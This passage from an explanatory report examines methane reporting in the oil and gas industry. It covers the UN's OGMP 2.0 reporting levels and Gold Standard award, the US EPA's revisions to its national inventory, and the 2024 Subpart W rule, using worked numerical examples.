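Level 5 guards against that by requiring a company to reconcile its estimates with site-level measurements. The company then reports a best estimate for the asset with its uncertainty. It may measure a representative sample of similar sites and extrapolate to the others. Under UNEP's guidance, it should also record how each site was operating during the measurement and allow for rare, large releases. A company can't rely on satellites alone unless a site's emissions are always above their detection limit, and it can't report zero emissions just because a satellite detected none.

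Members can start at any level, skip levels, and report different assets at different levels. They can also survey a site by aircraft before they have a Level 4 inventory for it, but they need that inventory to reach Level 5.

### What counts as Level 4

The partnership describes Level 4 as measurement-based, but the term covers a good deal of calculation. UNEP's *OGMP 2.0 Technical Clarification* (2026), which UNEP posted in July, explains that companies need information from the field about their actual equipment but don't necessarily need to put an instrument on each source. Engineering calculations and computer simulations are acceptable. So, in the right circumstances, are:

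- a manufacturer's emission rates, if they suit the operating conditions and the company has a way of noticing abnormal events;
- emission factors from high-quality academic or industry field campaigns;
- factors and methods that a regulator has approved, if they rest on representative measurements;
- data on individual sources from an aircraft or other site-level instrument.

Members can share measured factors if their equipment is similar enough, and they don't have to repeat Level 4 measurements every year. UNEP staff review what each company submits. UNEP says it doesn't endorse every method in the regulations it mentions.

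Simulations missed the open tank hatches in the US, and a company that uses simulations at Level 4 could repeat that mistake. The company would probably need a site-level measurement to discover the error.

The clarification also relaxes the 2022 guidance that companies use independent methods or technologies for the two estimates. They may now use the same technology for both if it can distinguish individual sources, has a public record of performance, and supplies a separate dataset for each estimate. Separate datasets can still share an error. For example, if the method for estimating wind speed gives values that are too low on every flight, the two estimates will agree but both will be too low.

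### A reconciliation with uncertainties

Suppose a company's source-level inventory for a gas plant is 100 kilograms of methane an hour, plus or minus 20%, and an aircraft measures 180, plus or minus 30%. The inventory's range is 80 to 120 and the aircraft's is 126 to 234. The ranges don't overlap, so the company sends a crew to investigate. The crew finds an unlit flare and an unlisted tank vent that together emit 60 kilograms an hour. Adding these emissions brings the inventory to 160, well within the aircraft's range.

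The company then has to work out a new uncertainty. A sample answer in a reporting template from UNEP (2026) shows how. It concerns a floating production vessel where site-level measurements suggested that the inventory understated emissions during loading. The company combines the uncertainty of its old inventory with that of the measurement of the source it added. In the gas plant, suppose the crew measured the extra 60 to within 30%, or 18 kilograms an hour. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

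√(20² + 18²) ≈ 27

and the company reports 160 ± 27 kilograms an hour.

Checking whether two ranges overlap is a lenient test. If the aircraft had measured 170, its range would have started at 119 and just overlapped the inventory's. But the difference of 70 would still have exceeded the combined error of √(20² + 51²) ≈ 55, so a careful operator would have sent the crew anyway.

These figures are hourly rates at the time of the flight, but the company has to report an annual total. Suppose the vent emits 20 kilograms an hour and has been open all year, while the unlit flare emits 40 and the maintenance log shows that it was out for 30 days. The annual total is 876 tonnes from the original inventory, 175 from the vent and 29 from the flare, or 1,080 tonnes, which is 23% more than the company would have reported without the aircraft. If the flare was actually out all year, the correct total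 is about 1,400 tonnes. So even after a successful reconciliation, the annual total can depend heavily on the accuracy of the maintenance log.

Under the 2026 clarification, an asset reaches Level 5 if the site-level measurement confirms the inventory, or if the two disagree and the company investigates and learns enough to correct its estimate. The company can postpone the detailed inventory until the following year if it has a plan for resolving the difference. Under the 2022 guidance, companies also include comparisons that failed to reconcile but led to further investigation. Level 5 is therefore stronger evidence that a company looked for missing methane than that it found all of it.

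### The Gold Standard

UNEP has described the requirements for the Gold Standard, the partnership's best-known award, in different ways. In the training slides, a company earns it by achieving Level 5. In its answers to common questions, UNEP instead requires Level 4 for all material assets, with "demonstrated efforts" to move to Level 5, and recommends first trying site-level measurements on about a third of the assets. UNEP 
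also calls this requirement "Level 4/5" in those answers, but UNEP (2026) now tells members that such notation is unclear and that an asset should be at one level or the other.

A member can also keep the award without data from a joint venture that another company runs, if it has made reasonable efforts to get the data. Under criteria that UNEP (2026) issued in January, its staff consider whether the member has focused on the ventures where its efforts would have the greatest impact.

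The distinction greatly affects the figures. Only 7% of world oil and gas production, from 238 assets, was at Level 5 in 2024, according to UNEP's *OGMP 2.0 on track to deliver measurement-based methane emissions reporting* (2026). Greentech Lead's *10 Facts from UNEP’s Methane Report* presents the 17% produced by 65 Gold Standard companies as meeting the highest reporting standard.

Gulf Times' *QatarEnergy earns coveted methane reporting status* (2026) reports, for example, that QatarEnergy received Gold Standard status for its 2025 data. UNEP had put none of Qatar's production at Level 5 in 2024 and expected 68% to reach it by 2027. The company may have progressed quickly, but the award alone doesn't prove that it did.

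### What members reported

UNEP published the partnership's latest annual report on 15 October 2026. According to the summary on UNEP's *The Oil & Gas Methane Partnership 2.0* page, the partnership has 163 member companies operating in 90 countries and covering 43% of world oil and gas production, and 69% of the emissions they report are now measurement-based. The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026) puts those emissions at about 2.5 million tonnes of methane.

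News coverage of the report could leave different impressions. ABC Color's *ONU* (2026) led with the 69%, while RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026) led with the UN's complaint that more than half of world production lacks credible methane data. Both can be true, because the 69% is a share of the methane that members report, while the UN's figure is a share of the world's oil and gas production. The UN's figure seems to be the 57% of production outside the partnership. If so, it is a rough estimate, since some companies outside it may measure their emissions well and some members still use generic factors.

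Neither figure shows how much of the world's methane companies have measured. If 69% of 2.5 million tonnes is measurement-based, that is 1.7 million tonnes, or about 2% of the 81 million tonnes that the IEA attributes to oil and gas. The 69% probably covers everything at Levels 4 and 5, in which case some of it comes from engineering calculations and simulations.

The 2.5 million tonnes is surprisingly little for companies of this size. The members that filed reports for 2024 operated 26% of world production, according to EDF's *Leveling Up 2025* (2025). At the world's average emission rate, they would emit around 21 million tonnes. Companies that volunteer for this scrutiny probably run cleaner sites than most, but an eightfold difference suggests that some members are also still failing to count some of their methane.

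UNEP's figures for Level 5 assets raise a similar question. In 2024 companies reported about 500,000 tonnes of methane from these assets, which produced just over 20 exajoules of oil and gas. That is an intensity of around 0.1% in energy terms, which UNEP says is 10 to 20 times lower than estimates for the industry as a whole. It is also roughly 0.025 kilograms per gigajoule, compared with the 0.16 that satellite researchers found for the Permian basin. These assets have at least had a site-level check, so good maintenance is a more plausible explanation for the low intensity than it would be at Level 3.

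Participation is very uneven between countries, as a selection from UNEP's March 2026 estimates shows.

| Country | Share of production at Level 5, 2024 | Expected at Level 5, 2027 | Share covered by members, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 32% | 81% | 99% |
| United Kingdom | 27% | 55% | 83% |
| United States | 13% | 38% | 50% |
| Australia | 10% | 42% | 93% |
| Canada | 3% | 14% | 20% |
| Qatar | 0% | 68% | 97% |
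| Saudi Arabia | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| World | 7% | 26% | 43% |

The October report has newer figures for some of them. According to The Queenslander, 21% of the Australian industry met the highest standard and UNEP expected 61% to do so by 2027. It also describes how Woodside, an Australian producer, traced 70% of the methane from one facility to three turbines. Changing the guidance on the turbines' minimum load could save 700 tonnes a year.

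### Why reported emissions fall and then rise

EDF compared operators at different levels and found that methane intensity, in kilograms per barrel of oil equivalent, is highest at Levels 1 and 2, lower at Levels 3 and 4, and rises again at Level 5. EDF had already described this "u-curve" in its review of the 2023 data. The field studies might instead lead one to expect a company's reported methane to rise each time its data improve.

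EDF suggests that intensity falls at first because some generic emission factors are too high and because companies repair leaks and replace gas-driven devices as they go. It attributes the later rise to site-level surveys, which detect sources that ground crews missed.

But the curve could also appear even if no company's figures changed. If the operators at Levels 3 and 4 ran mostly offshore platforms with few leaks, and the others ran mostly leaky onshore wells, a chart of intensity by level would have the same shape. Telling the two explanations apart requires following individual companies.

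Devon, a US producer, moved to Level 5 after it extended aerial surveys to everything it operates, and its reported emissions rose by 309%. Cheniere, which exports liquefied natural gas from the US, reported a 379% increase when it replaced factor-based estimates with a measurement-informed inventory. In its surveys, as much as 58% of emissions came from places that crews with infrared cameras couldn't reach. Cheniere started from a low base, and says its methane emissions still amount to less than 0.03% of the gas it liquefies. Newly found methane is a much better explanation for both companies' increases than asset purchases or sales, which are rarely large enough to quadruple a company's emissions within a year.

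The Italian company Eni also reached Level 5 in 2024, and reported 60% less methane than the year before. Most of the drop occurred because Eni changed its reporting boundaries to exclude assets that it only co-operates. EDF calculates that without this change the fall would have been 5%, so better measurement didn't lead to a rise in reported emissions.

The evidence for the first half of the curve is weaker. In 2024 members' reported emissions from the assets they operate rose by 57%, while their production rose by 29%. EDF concludes that newer members emit more per barrel. Since newcomers tend to join at lower levels, they would raise the left side of the curve even if no existing member's figures fell. But EDF's conclusion is also uncertain, because the 57% includes the jumps at companies like Devon. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, is likely to be an exception to the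 curve, since EDF expects its estimates for tanks and vents to rise as it moves assets to Level 4.

Companies that stayed at Level 5 in 2024 reported lower intensity that year, as they would if they were repairing the leaks they had found. This is encouraging, but only seven members had reported at least half of their emissions at Level 5 the year before. By 2024 there were 31, so the next few years of data should be a better test.

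So reported emissions rise at Level 5 largely because companies find more methane, at least in the best-documented cases, while different assets may well account for much of the earlier fall. A company that starts measuring properly can therefore appear to emit several times more than a competitor that still multiplies its valve count by a generic emission factor. EDF advises investors to accept the higher figure at first and press for reductions afterwards.

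### What the partnership leaves to companies

Membership is voluntary. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iran have no production in the partnership, and a member that misses its deadlines loses the Gold Standard or never gets it, but can remain a member. UNEP responds that the partnership keeps growing. It would cover well over half of world production if the companies that have signalled an interest in joining did so. However, growth in commitments has not yet brought a visible fall in emissions. The IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* reports that company pledges of near-zero emissions covered less than 20% of oil and gas production in 2021 and now cover more than half.

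Members also have a lot of freedom in how they measure. The 2022 guidance calls itself "not prescriptive" and lets operators decide which instruments to use, how often to measure, and which sites are similar enough for one to stand in for another. UNEP defends this flexibility by arguing that sites differ too much for one sampling plan to suit them all and that measurement technology is changing quickly. Every member company has a seat on the Steering Group, which approves the rules by consensus, so in principle a single company can hold up a stricter rule. UNEP staff review each company's plans and methods, and *Documentation for OGMP 2.0 level 4 and level 5 methods*, from the industry group OGCI, lists what companies should submit so that UNEP can judge them consistently.

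The public sees much less than UNEP does. UNEP publishes each company's target and its total emissions, divided by level and main source. Figures for individual assets or countries stay confidential unless the company agrees to release them. UNEP cites competition law as the reason. Scientists who measure emissions from a member's gas plant by flying over it therefore usually have no published figure to compare with their own. Outsiders also cannot follow the same assets from Level 3 to Level 5, although doing so would settle most of the argument about the u-curve.

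UNEP's methane observatory checks the reports itself. According to Carreras and colleagues, its staff compare a company's list of assets with outside databases, look for unusual values and trends, and review the company's account of its methods. They also compare reports with satellite detections and scientific studies, and can commission measurements of a particular asset. Many of these checks test whether a report is complete and plausible, but only an outside measurement can show that a reported figure is wrong. UNEP also has competing interests, because it recruits the companies whose reports it assesses.

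Outside reviewers don't necessarily verify the amount of emissions a company reports. A University of Texas laboratory reproduced the output of Cheniere's emissions model and confirmed that it followed published protocols. ERM, a consultancy, gave the company's reporting limited assurance, which EDF describes as a check on procedure and not a validation of the amounts.

A pilot study under way in the Greater Green River Basin, in the western United States, comes closer than the basin surveys to testing what companies reported. *Assessing OGMP 2.0-reported asset-level methane emissions using independent atmospheric measurements* (Stavropoulou, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) compares operators' Level 5 estimates with two regional estimates of emissions. The team is also examining whether the approach would work elsewhere.

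EU law adds to the pressure for independent verification by requiring it even of producers aligned with the partnership, according to the University of Texas's *A protocol for independent verification of methane emissions* (2026). UNEP has since issued its own guide to verifying Level 5, dated 19 November 2026 on its *Resources* page.

### A model for regulators

Carreras and colleagues advise governments on how to turn the voluntary scheme into law, and much of their advice addresses these limits. A regulator can cover every operator in the country, so it does not need the longer deadline the partnership allows for joint ventures. It can require companies to describe how they chose and sampled their sites, and it can publish emissions for each asset, removing the coordinates if national security requires it.

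The paper separates measurement from rules about equipment and maintenance. Governments already know enough to restrict venting and flaring, and the paper recommends that they start while operators work towards Level 5. Limits on how much an operator may emit would come later, once Level 5 reporting applies. For regulators or buyers that want proof, UNEP issues an assurance document for each asset it has confirmed at Level 5, and a commercial auditor can provide a separate certificate.

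Governments would save some work by copying the framework, because member companies already produce oil and gas in many of their countries and the EU has based its reporting rules on it. But they would have to settle questions that the partnership leaves open, such as how often operators must measure and which methods are good enough. Those questions become more contentious once there is a legal limit. A company that finds an unlit flare has to report higher emissions under the voluntary scheme, but under a limit it might also be fined, which would give it a financial reason to choose the instrument or the day least likely to reveal the flare.

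## How the US EPA has revised its national methane inventory

The EPA has revised its estimates of oil and gas methane up and down many times since its first national inventory, which an EPA briefing dates to 1993. Outside studies prompted several of these revisions, but the agency has mostly adopted measurements of particular kinds of equipment and kept measurements of whole regions out of its totals. The national estimate is still proportionally at least as far below the estimates from field studies as it was in 2018.

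### How a recalculation works

Each edition covers every year from 1990 to two years before publication. When the EPA gets better data or finds a better method, it recalculates the earlier years too, so that a change of method doesn't look like a change in emissions. Suppose new measurements raise the emission factor for a tank from 2 tonnes a year to 3. If the EPA used the new factor only for the latest year, reported emissions from tanks would rise by half, even if the number of tanks and their actual emissions had stayed the same.

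The table compares figures for 2022 in the EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* (2024) with those in the 2025 edition, which the agency completed but did not publish.

| Methane emitted in 2022 (thousand tonnes) | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumatic controllers at gas wells | 644 | 712 |
| Equipment leaks at gas wells | 385 | 410 |
| Storage tanks at gathering stations | 310 | 245 |
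| Gulf offshore gas production, vents and leaks | 23 | 3 |
| All natural gas systems | 6,182 | 6,173 |
| Pneumatic controllers at oil wells | 694 | 662 |
| Gulf offshore oil production, vents and leaks | 164 | 86 |
| All petroleum systems | 1,414 | 1,295 |

The natural gas total changed little because larger changes within it cancelled out. Many of these came from companies correcting their facility reports and from updated well counts. The offshore figures fell because the EPA switched to newer federal data on platforms in the Gulf. It used emission factors from the 2021 data for 2020 onwards, kept the factors from the 2017 data for 2016 to 2018, and averaged the two sets of factors for 2019. The revisions also changed the 1990 figure for natural gas by about 0.4%.

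For many sources, the EPA has good data from the early 1990s and then none until 2011, the first year covered by companies' facility reports. It fills the gap by linear interpolation, which assumes that a value changed by the same amount each year. If a factor was 10 in 1992 and 5 in 2011, the interpolated value for 2001 would be about 7.6.

Comparing figures from different editions of the inventory can give the wrong trend. In the 2025 edition, the EPA estimated that methane emissions from petroleum systems rose 5%, from 1.30 million tonnes in 2022 to 1.36 million in 2023. It had lowered the 2022 figure from 1.41 million in the 2024 edition, and comparing that older figure with the 2023 estimate would show a 4% fall.

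Units cause similar trouble because the EPA's main tables convert methane into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and the conversion factor has changed. Older editions multiplied the tonnage of methane by 21, later ones by 25, and current ones by 28. The move from 25 to 28 raises the printed figure for the same amount of methane by 12%.

### The larger revisions of 2011 to 2017

The EPA made much larger revisions in the early 2010s. Its 2010 inventory estimated that natural gas systems had emitted about 4.6 million tonnes of methane in 2008. In the 2011 edition, the EPA raised its estimate for 2008 to about 10.1 million tonnes because it had new information, much of it from companies in a voluntary EPA programme, on the gas released when crews clear liquids from wells or finish newly fractured ones.

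Two industry associations then surveyed their members and reported much less venting from well-clearing than the EPA had assumed. The EPA used the survey in its 2013 edition and cut its estimate for 2010 from about 10.3 million tonnes to 6.8 million. Within three years, the agency had more than doubled its estimate and then cut it by a third, mostly by revising its figures for a few activities at gas wells. Both changes relied heavily on what companies told the agency about their own operations, not on measurements of total methane in the air, and the companies had an obvious interest in the result.

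The EPA had better evidence for the 2016 edition. It had several years of facility reports, which showed how much equipment operators had, and university teams had published new measurements of gathering stations, long-distance pipelines and city gas networks. The agency raised its estimate of oil and gas methane for 2013 by about a third, from 7.3 million tonnes, but lowered its figure for local distribution because of the measurements from city networks.

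The EPA reversed part of the increase a year later. Its 2016 edition gave about 9.8 million tonnes for 2014, and its 2017 edition gave 8.1 million for 2015. Most of that difference came from another recalculation. Alvarez and colleagues compared the 8.1 million with their own estimate of 13 million, and the gap would have been noticeably smaller if they had used the 2016 edition.

### Blowouts and other accidents

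Multiplying an emission factor by a count of equipment can't capture a single large accident, so the EPA has added some accidents to the inventory separately. In the 2017 edition, it added the leak at Aliso Canyon, a gas storage field near Los Angeles, which released roughly 100,000 tonnes of methane between October 2015 and February 2016. It later added well blowouts, including one in Ohio in 2018 that released about 60,000 tonnes, according to researchers using satellite data.

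These additions barely changed the total. Aliso Canyon, among the worst gas leaks in US history, amounted to little more than 1% of the EPA's estimate of annual oil and gas methane emissions. The additions matter more as a precedent, because the EPA took the amounts for well blowouts directly from top-down studies. It could do so because it knew which well had failed and when, so it could easily assign the methane to the right inventory category.

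### Which outside findings the EPA adopted

The EPA sorts outside studies into two types. Studies that measure particular equipment or activities "can lead to direct improvements" in the inventory. The agency treats top-down studies as general indications that an estimate may be too high or too low.

The 2025 edition of the EPA's inventory uses published measurements for leaks and compressors at transmission and storage stations, for gathering stations, for city pipelines, and for gas that escapes after the customer's meter, such as from home appliances. Gathering now accounts for 1.4 million tonnes, a quarter of the methane from natural gas systems. Leaks after the meter add another 0.5 million tonnes.

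Outside researchers have had less influence on the estimates for wells and the equipment around them, where most of the gap lies. The EPA takes many of its emission factors for these sources from companies' facility reports. For many other sources at oil fields, it has used the same factor for every year since 1990. Its main references still include its 1990s study with the Gas Research Institute.

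The largest finding the EPA has not adopted is a 2021 estimate by Rutherford and colleagues that tanks at production sites emitted 2.3 million tonnes more methane in 2015 than the inventory reported. In the 2025 edition, the EPA's summary of methane from petroleum systems puts tanks at oil wells under "other sources", which together come to 119,000 tonnes for 2023. All onshore production sites, oil and gas together, come to about 2.7 million tonnes, so the total cannot include anything close to the extra methane that Rutherford and colleagues estimated.

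The EPA says its main difficulty with top-down studies is finding a fair basis for comparison. A study should cover the same period and area as the inventory figure, and should compare its results with the inventory itself rather than another database such as EDGAR. The agency also refers to "unassigned high emitters", large sources that researchers detect but cannot trace to specific equipment. It says it will keep assessing studies that compare top-down and bottom-up estimates, and these studies might explain the unassigned sources.

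UN reporting rules also make it harder for the EPA to use regional totals from aircraft surveys. The agency follows the IPCC's guidelines, under which governments report emissions by type of source and keep their methods consistent over time. It would therefore have to divide a survey's total among types of source and decide what to assume for 1990, the inventory's first year.

These are reasonable objections to simply scaling up the inventory to match aircraft measurements, particularly as some regional surveys found less methane than the inventories listed. They are much weaker against Rutherford and colleagues, who worked component by component and identified which lines were wrong. Their tank figure is based on a single gas field, which is a good reason for caution, but the company reports that the EPA uses instead largely omit emissions from open hatches.

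In December 2024, the EPA asked for comments on using revised leak factors from the facility reporting rule in a future edition of its inventory. One commenter had concerns about the new factors for equipment leaks but supported using data from companies' leak surveys. The EPA deferred the decision and has not published an edition since.

### The National Academies and the methane map

In 2018 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published *Improving Characterization of Anthropogenic Methane Emissions in the United States*. The EPA cites it in the draft of its 2025 inventory. The Academies' committee wanted researchers to use top-down and bottom-up methods together to check each other. It recommended a detailed map of the inventory that scientists could test against methane observed in the air, because a single national total is almost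 impossible to check from an aircraft.

The EPA now has such a map, which gives monthly estimates for the country in cells of 0.1 degrees, roughly 10 kilometres across. This resolves much of the agency's complaint about unfair comparisons. MacKay et al. and Williams et al. both compared their results with the map, but their papers appeared in 2026, after the EPA had finished its last edition, so it isn't known how the agency would have responded to them.

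### How large a gap remained

The 2025 edition puts 2023 methane emissions at 5.8 million tonnes from natural gas systems and 1.36 million from petroleum systems, or about 7.2 million together. Abandoned wells, which the EPA lists separately, add 0.3 million. Emissions from natural gas systems fell 6% from 2022.

The combined total is less than MacKay and colleagues found that year in the areas they flew over alone. The rough national estimates from the field studies, about 11 to 15 million tonnes, are 1.6 to 2.1 times the EPA's new figure, compared with 1.6 times for 2015. Several years of revisions clearly haven't closed the gap, but it would be rash to conclude that it has widened, because the areas and kinds of source don't match exactly.

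The EPA's margins of error don't cover the difference. It gives a 95% range of 10% below to 11% above its estimate for natural gas, and 13% below to 24% above for petroleum. Even if both figures were at the top of their ranges, the total would be only 8.1 million tonnes. The agency acknowledges that the ranges include only the uncertainties it could quantify. They leave out measurement errors, unrepresentative data and misreporting, which are the problems that the field studies point to.

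The trend is also a little more uncertain than it looks. According to the inventory, methane from onshore production sites fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and about two-thirds of the fall came from pneumatic controllers. Operators have been replacing these devices, so some of the decline is probably real. But the inventory includes little methane from open hatches, so it wouldn't show whether open hatches had become more or less common.

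### The editions of 2025 and 2026

The US must submit its inventory to the UN by 15 April each year. In 2025 the EPA had finished the report but did not publish or submit it. The day before the deadline, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) requested it under the Freedom of Information Act (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records*, 2025). EDF's *EPA Releases U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory in Response to EDF FOIA Request* (2025) announced on 8 May that the agency had provided the report, and EDF put it online. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Enviros release climate emissions data after EPA refused* (2025) quotes an E&E News report that this was the first time the US had failed to meet the UN climate treaty's reporting obligation.

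The document is therefore the EPA's own work, although the agency has never issued it. The EPA's inventory page, updated in June 2026, still lists the 1990 to 2022 edition as the latest. The next edition appears there only as a draft, for which the comment period closed in March 2025. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*, writes that the agency never explained the change, which came as President Trump closed climate programmes.

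The EPA had not published an official 2026 edition by then either. In April, Lyon (2026) wrote on EDF's blog, in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*, that the agency did not seem to have started on one. Its legal duty to do so will lapse in February 2027, when the US withdrawal from the UN climate convention takes effect.

The gas industry had wanted the EPA to keep publishing the figures. In a January 2025 letter to the incoming administration, obtained by the National Security Archive (2026), a lawyer for the American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, wrote that the EPA's data allowed the association to show how far utilities had cut methane. In the 2025 edition of the inventory, emissions from local distribution are 70% lower in 2023 than in 1990. The EPA attributes the drop to plastic pipes and better stations, but it also uses newer measurements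 for recent years than for early ones. If the newer method underestimates emissions, part of the reported drop comes from the change in method.

In a 2025 internal briefing, also among the records, EPA staff warned that outside groups' estimates would lack the same transparency, peer review and documentation. The University of Maryland has since tried to meet that standard. On 15 April 2026 it published *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, by Desai, Camobreco and colleagues (2026), which covers 1990 to 2024. Its Center for Global Sustainability designed the inventory for continuity with the EPA's editions, so it uses the same methods. Any bias in the EPA's factors for tanks and leaks will therefore carry over until the university changes them. According to Lyon, the university plans to improve the methods in later editions.

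## The 2024 US facility reporting rule and the move to suspend it

Unlike the UN partnership, which is voluntary, Subpart W requires large oil and gas operators in the United States to report their greenhouse gas emissions to the EPA every year. In 2024 the EPA rewrote the rule so that more of the figures would come from measurement. A year later the agency proposed to suspend Subpart W until the 2030s. No company has yet had to file a report under the full 2024 rule.

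### Subpart W before 2024

The rule dates from 2010 and applies to facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or about 890 tonnes if all of it were methane. It covers ten industry segments, from offshore platforms to city gas networks. In onshore production, a "facility" means all the wells that one operator runs in the same geological basin, so several hundred small wells across a few counties can count as one large facility. According to the National Security Archive, nearly 2,300 facilities reported a total of 322 million tonnes in 2023, much of it carbon dioxide from burning fuel.

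Operators calculated most of their methane with the kinds of emission factors and simulations that the field studies later called into question. A November 2016 revision, listed in the EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, moved partway towards measurement by adding survey methods and emission factors for leaking equipment. Instead of counting every valve, an operator could send a crew to look for leaks, often with an infrared camera, and multiply the number of leaking valves by the average size of a leak. Repairing valves then lowers the methane an operator reports, which it didn't do under the plain count, but the size of each leak is still assumed.

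The reporting form had no place for some sources, such as well blowouts. An operator whose well blew out could complete the form correctly and still omit most of its methane emissions for that year.

### A price on each reported tonne

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which gave the EPA two years to revise Subpart W. The act required reports to be "based on empirical data" and to accurately reflect a facility's total methane emissions. It also created a charge on methane. This was the first charge the federal government had put directly on a greenhouse gas, according to *'And Not Much More'*, an investigation by Fieldnotes, a group that monitors the oil and gas industry. The rate was $900 a tonne for 2024 emissions, $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 from 2026 on.

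Only facilities above the 25,000-tonne threshold owed the charge, and only on methane above an allowance. For a production facility that sells gas, the allowance was 0.2% of the gas it sold. A company that sold 500,000 tonnes of gas from one basin in a year would have an allowance of roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane. If it reported 1,800 tonnes, it would pay for 800, which comes to $720,000 at the first rate and $1.2 million at the last.

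If open tank hatches release another 1,000 tonnes a year that the approved calculation leaves out, a more accurate calculation would add $900,000 to $1.5 million to this company's annual charge. Before 2022, an emission factor that was too low made a company look cleaner than it was. Under the charge, it would also have saved the company money. Many companies stood to pay, since Rutherford and colleagues had estimated that onshore production sites lost an average of 1.3% of gas output, more than six times the allowance.

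### What the EPA changed in 2024

The EPA published the new rule on 14 May 2024. The EPA's *Final Rule* (2024), a fact sheet, explains that the agency had learned of potentially significant sources with no calculation method in Subpart W, partly from observations of methane in the air. The rule added several of them:

- tanks for the water that comes up with oil and gas, which has gas dissolved in it;
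- drilling mud, which picks up gas underground and releases it at the surface;
- the crankcases of engines, where gas slips past the pistons;
- units that remove nitrogen from natural gas;
- "other large release events", a category for blowouts, failed equipment and similar accidents.

It also made more segments report sources such as pneumatic devices and dehydrators, which only some segments had covered before.

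Another change drew less attention but could have mattered a great deal to researchers. Producers would have to report most of their data by well pad, and gathering companies by gathering site. Previously, a scientist who had measured emissions from the air over thirty of a company's well pads usually had only a basin-wide figure to compare them with. With a figure for each pad, outsiders could check a named company's report against measurements taken over its own sites.

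The threshold for a large release event is 100 kilograms of methane an hour, however long the release lasts. A release of 150 kilograms an hour that a crew stops after one hour counts, though it emits only 150 kilograms in total. A tank that vents 90 kilograms an hour all year emits nearly 800 tonnes but falls below the threshold, so the operator has to account for it with the ordinary methods for tanks, which had missed many open hatches. The MethaneSAT team attributes 70% of US onshore oil and gas methane to sources below 100 kilograms an hour, so on that estimate the new category could cover at most 30% of those emissions.

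Reported emissions also depend on how long a release lasted. If the operator's records don't show when it began, the rule assumes it began at the last survey that found no such release or 91 days before its discovery, whichever is later. A plume of 200 kilograms an hour would emit about 437 tonnes in 91 days, and the operator would owe about $655,000 at the full rate of the charge. If the operator can prove that the plume lasted two days, the total falls to less than 10 tonnes and the charge to about $14,000. Frequent surveys and good maintenance logs could therefore legitimately save an operator a lot of money.

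For the first time in the reporting programme, companies could use aircraft or satellite data to estimate these events. The EPA allowed such data for a facility's ordinary emissions only in a few uses, such as testing flares. It also did not require companies to compare their total for a site with an independent site-level measurement, as the UN partnership does at Level 5.

Companies have to account for outside evidence in their reports only when it comes through the Super Emitter Program. Under its separate 2024 rule on emission limits, the EPA certifies outside groups to look for methane releases of at least 100 kilograms an hour with technology such as satellites. A certified group sends its detection to the EPA, which reviews it and notifies the operator. The operator then has to investigate and take the notice into account in its Subpart W report.

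These notices are the only third-party information that operators must consider. If a university team publishes an image of a plume without submitting it through the programme, the operator may ignore it when reporting. The restriction protects companies from poor or malicious claims. It also means that a survey like Sherwin and colleagues', with nearly a million measurements, would not by itself have obliged anyone to correct a report.

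In October 2026 the EPA proposed abolishing the programme as part of a wider loosening of its emission limits, citing legal concerns and doubts that the programme is needed, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Companies would no longer be required to account in their reports for emissions detected by outside parties. Comments on the proposal are due by 18 December, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026).

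The methane a company reports from its flares depends on how much it assumes the flame destroys. The usual assumption had been 98%. The 2024 rule keeps 98% for operators who monitor their flares most closely, and sets 95% for an intermediate group and 92% for everyone else. For every 1,000 tonnes of methane sent to a flare, an operator assigned 98% has to report 20 tonnes escaping, while one assigned 92% has to report 80 tonnes, four times as much.

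The EPA was more lenient about measuring the gas sent to the flare. It had proposed continuous flow monitoring, plus either continuous analysers or quarterly sampling to determine the gas's composition, but it dropped these requirements after companies objected (EPA, *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule*, 2024). If an operator estimates the flow at half its true value, its reported flare emissions will also be half what they should be, whichever percentage applies.

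### How much reported emissions might rise

People in the industry expected the new rule to raise their reported emissions. The National Security Archive quotes an energy analyst who warned a private trade meeting in 2023 of a "major PR headache". "Things that historically potentially had gone unreported will now have to be reported," the analyst said. The remark is not an admission of fraud, because the old rule had never required companies to report several of these things.

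Forecasts of the rise differ widely. In 2025 an industry consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would increase by four to ten times. In spring 2026 another consultant told a gas conference to expect a rise of roughly 16%. Both could be right, since the first forecast covered only some companies and the second apparently covered reported emissions as a whole. A company with old tanks, many engines and a blowout would see a much larger increase than one that sells gas from new wells with electric equipment.

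The methane emissions that Devon and Cheniere reported to the UN partnership rose fourfold or more after the companies adopted site-level surveys or a measurement-informed inventory. But Subpart W doesn't require site-level surveys, so most operators would probably see a smaller change. One large producer, EQT, said in July 2026 that the revised rule was one reason its reported methane had risen in 2025.

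If 16% is about right, the rule would have closed only a small part of the gap that field studies found. Adding 16% to the 7.2 million tonnes in the EPA's last national estimate gives about 8.4 million, while the field studies point to between 11 and 15 million. This comparison is rough because the national estimate draws heavily on facility reports but is not their sum. A correction that small would make the industry's alarm a little hard to explain, unless companies were more worried about the charge or about what outsiders could learn from the well-pad data.

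### Measuring only when it pays

In the 2024 rule, the EPA let companies measure emissions from equipment leaks, pneumatic devices, compressors and several other sources "as an alternative to population emission factors". Companies could also keep using the factors, and leaving them this choice may be the most consequential part of the rule. Congress had asked for something similar in the 2022 act, which required that operators be able to submit their own data to show how much they owed.

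The trouble with a free choice is easiest to see with invented numbers. Take 100 sites, of which half emit 4 tonnes a year from some kind of device and half emit 16. The default factor is 10 tonnes a site, which is exactly the true average, so if everyone uses it the reported total is 1,000 tonnes and correct. Now let the operator measure wherever it likes. It measures the 50 good sites and reports 4 tonnes for each, and uses the default for the 50 bad ones:

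50 × 4 + 50 × 10 = 700 tonnes

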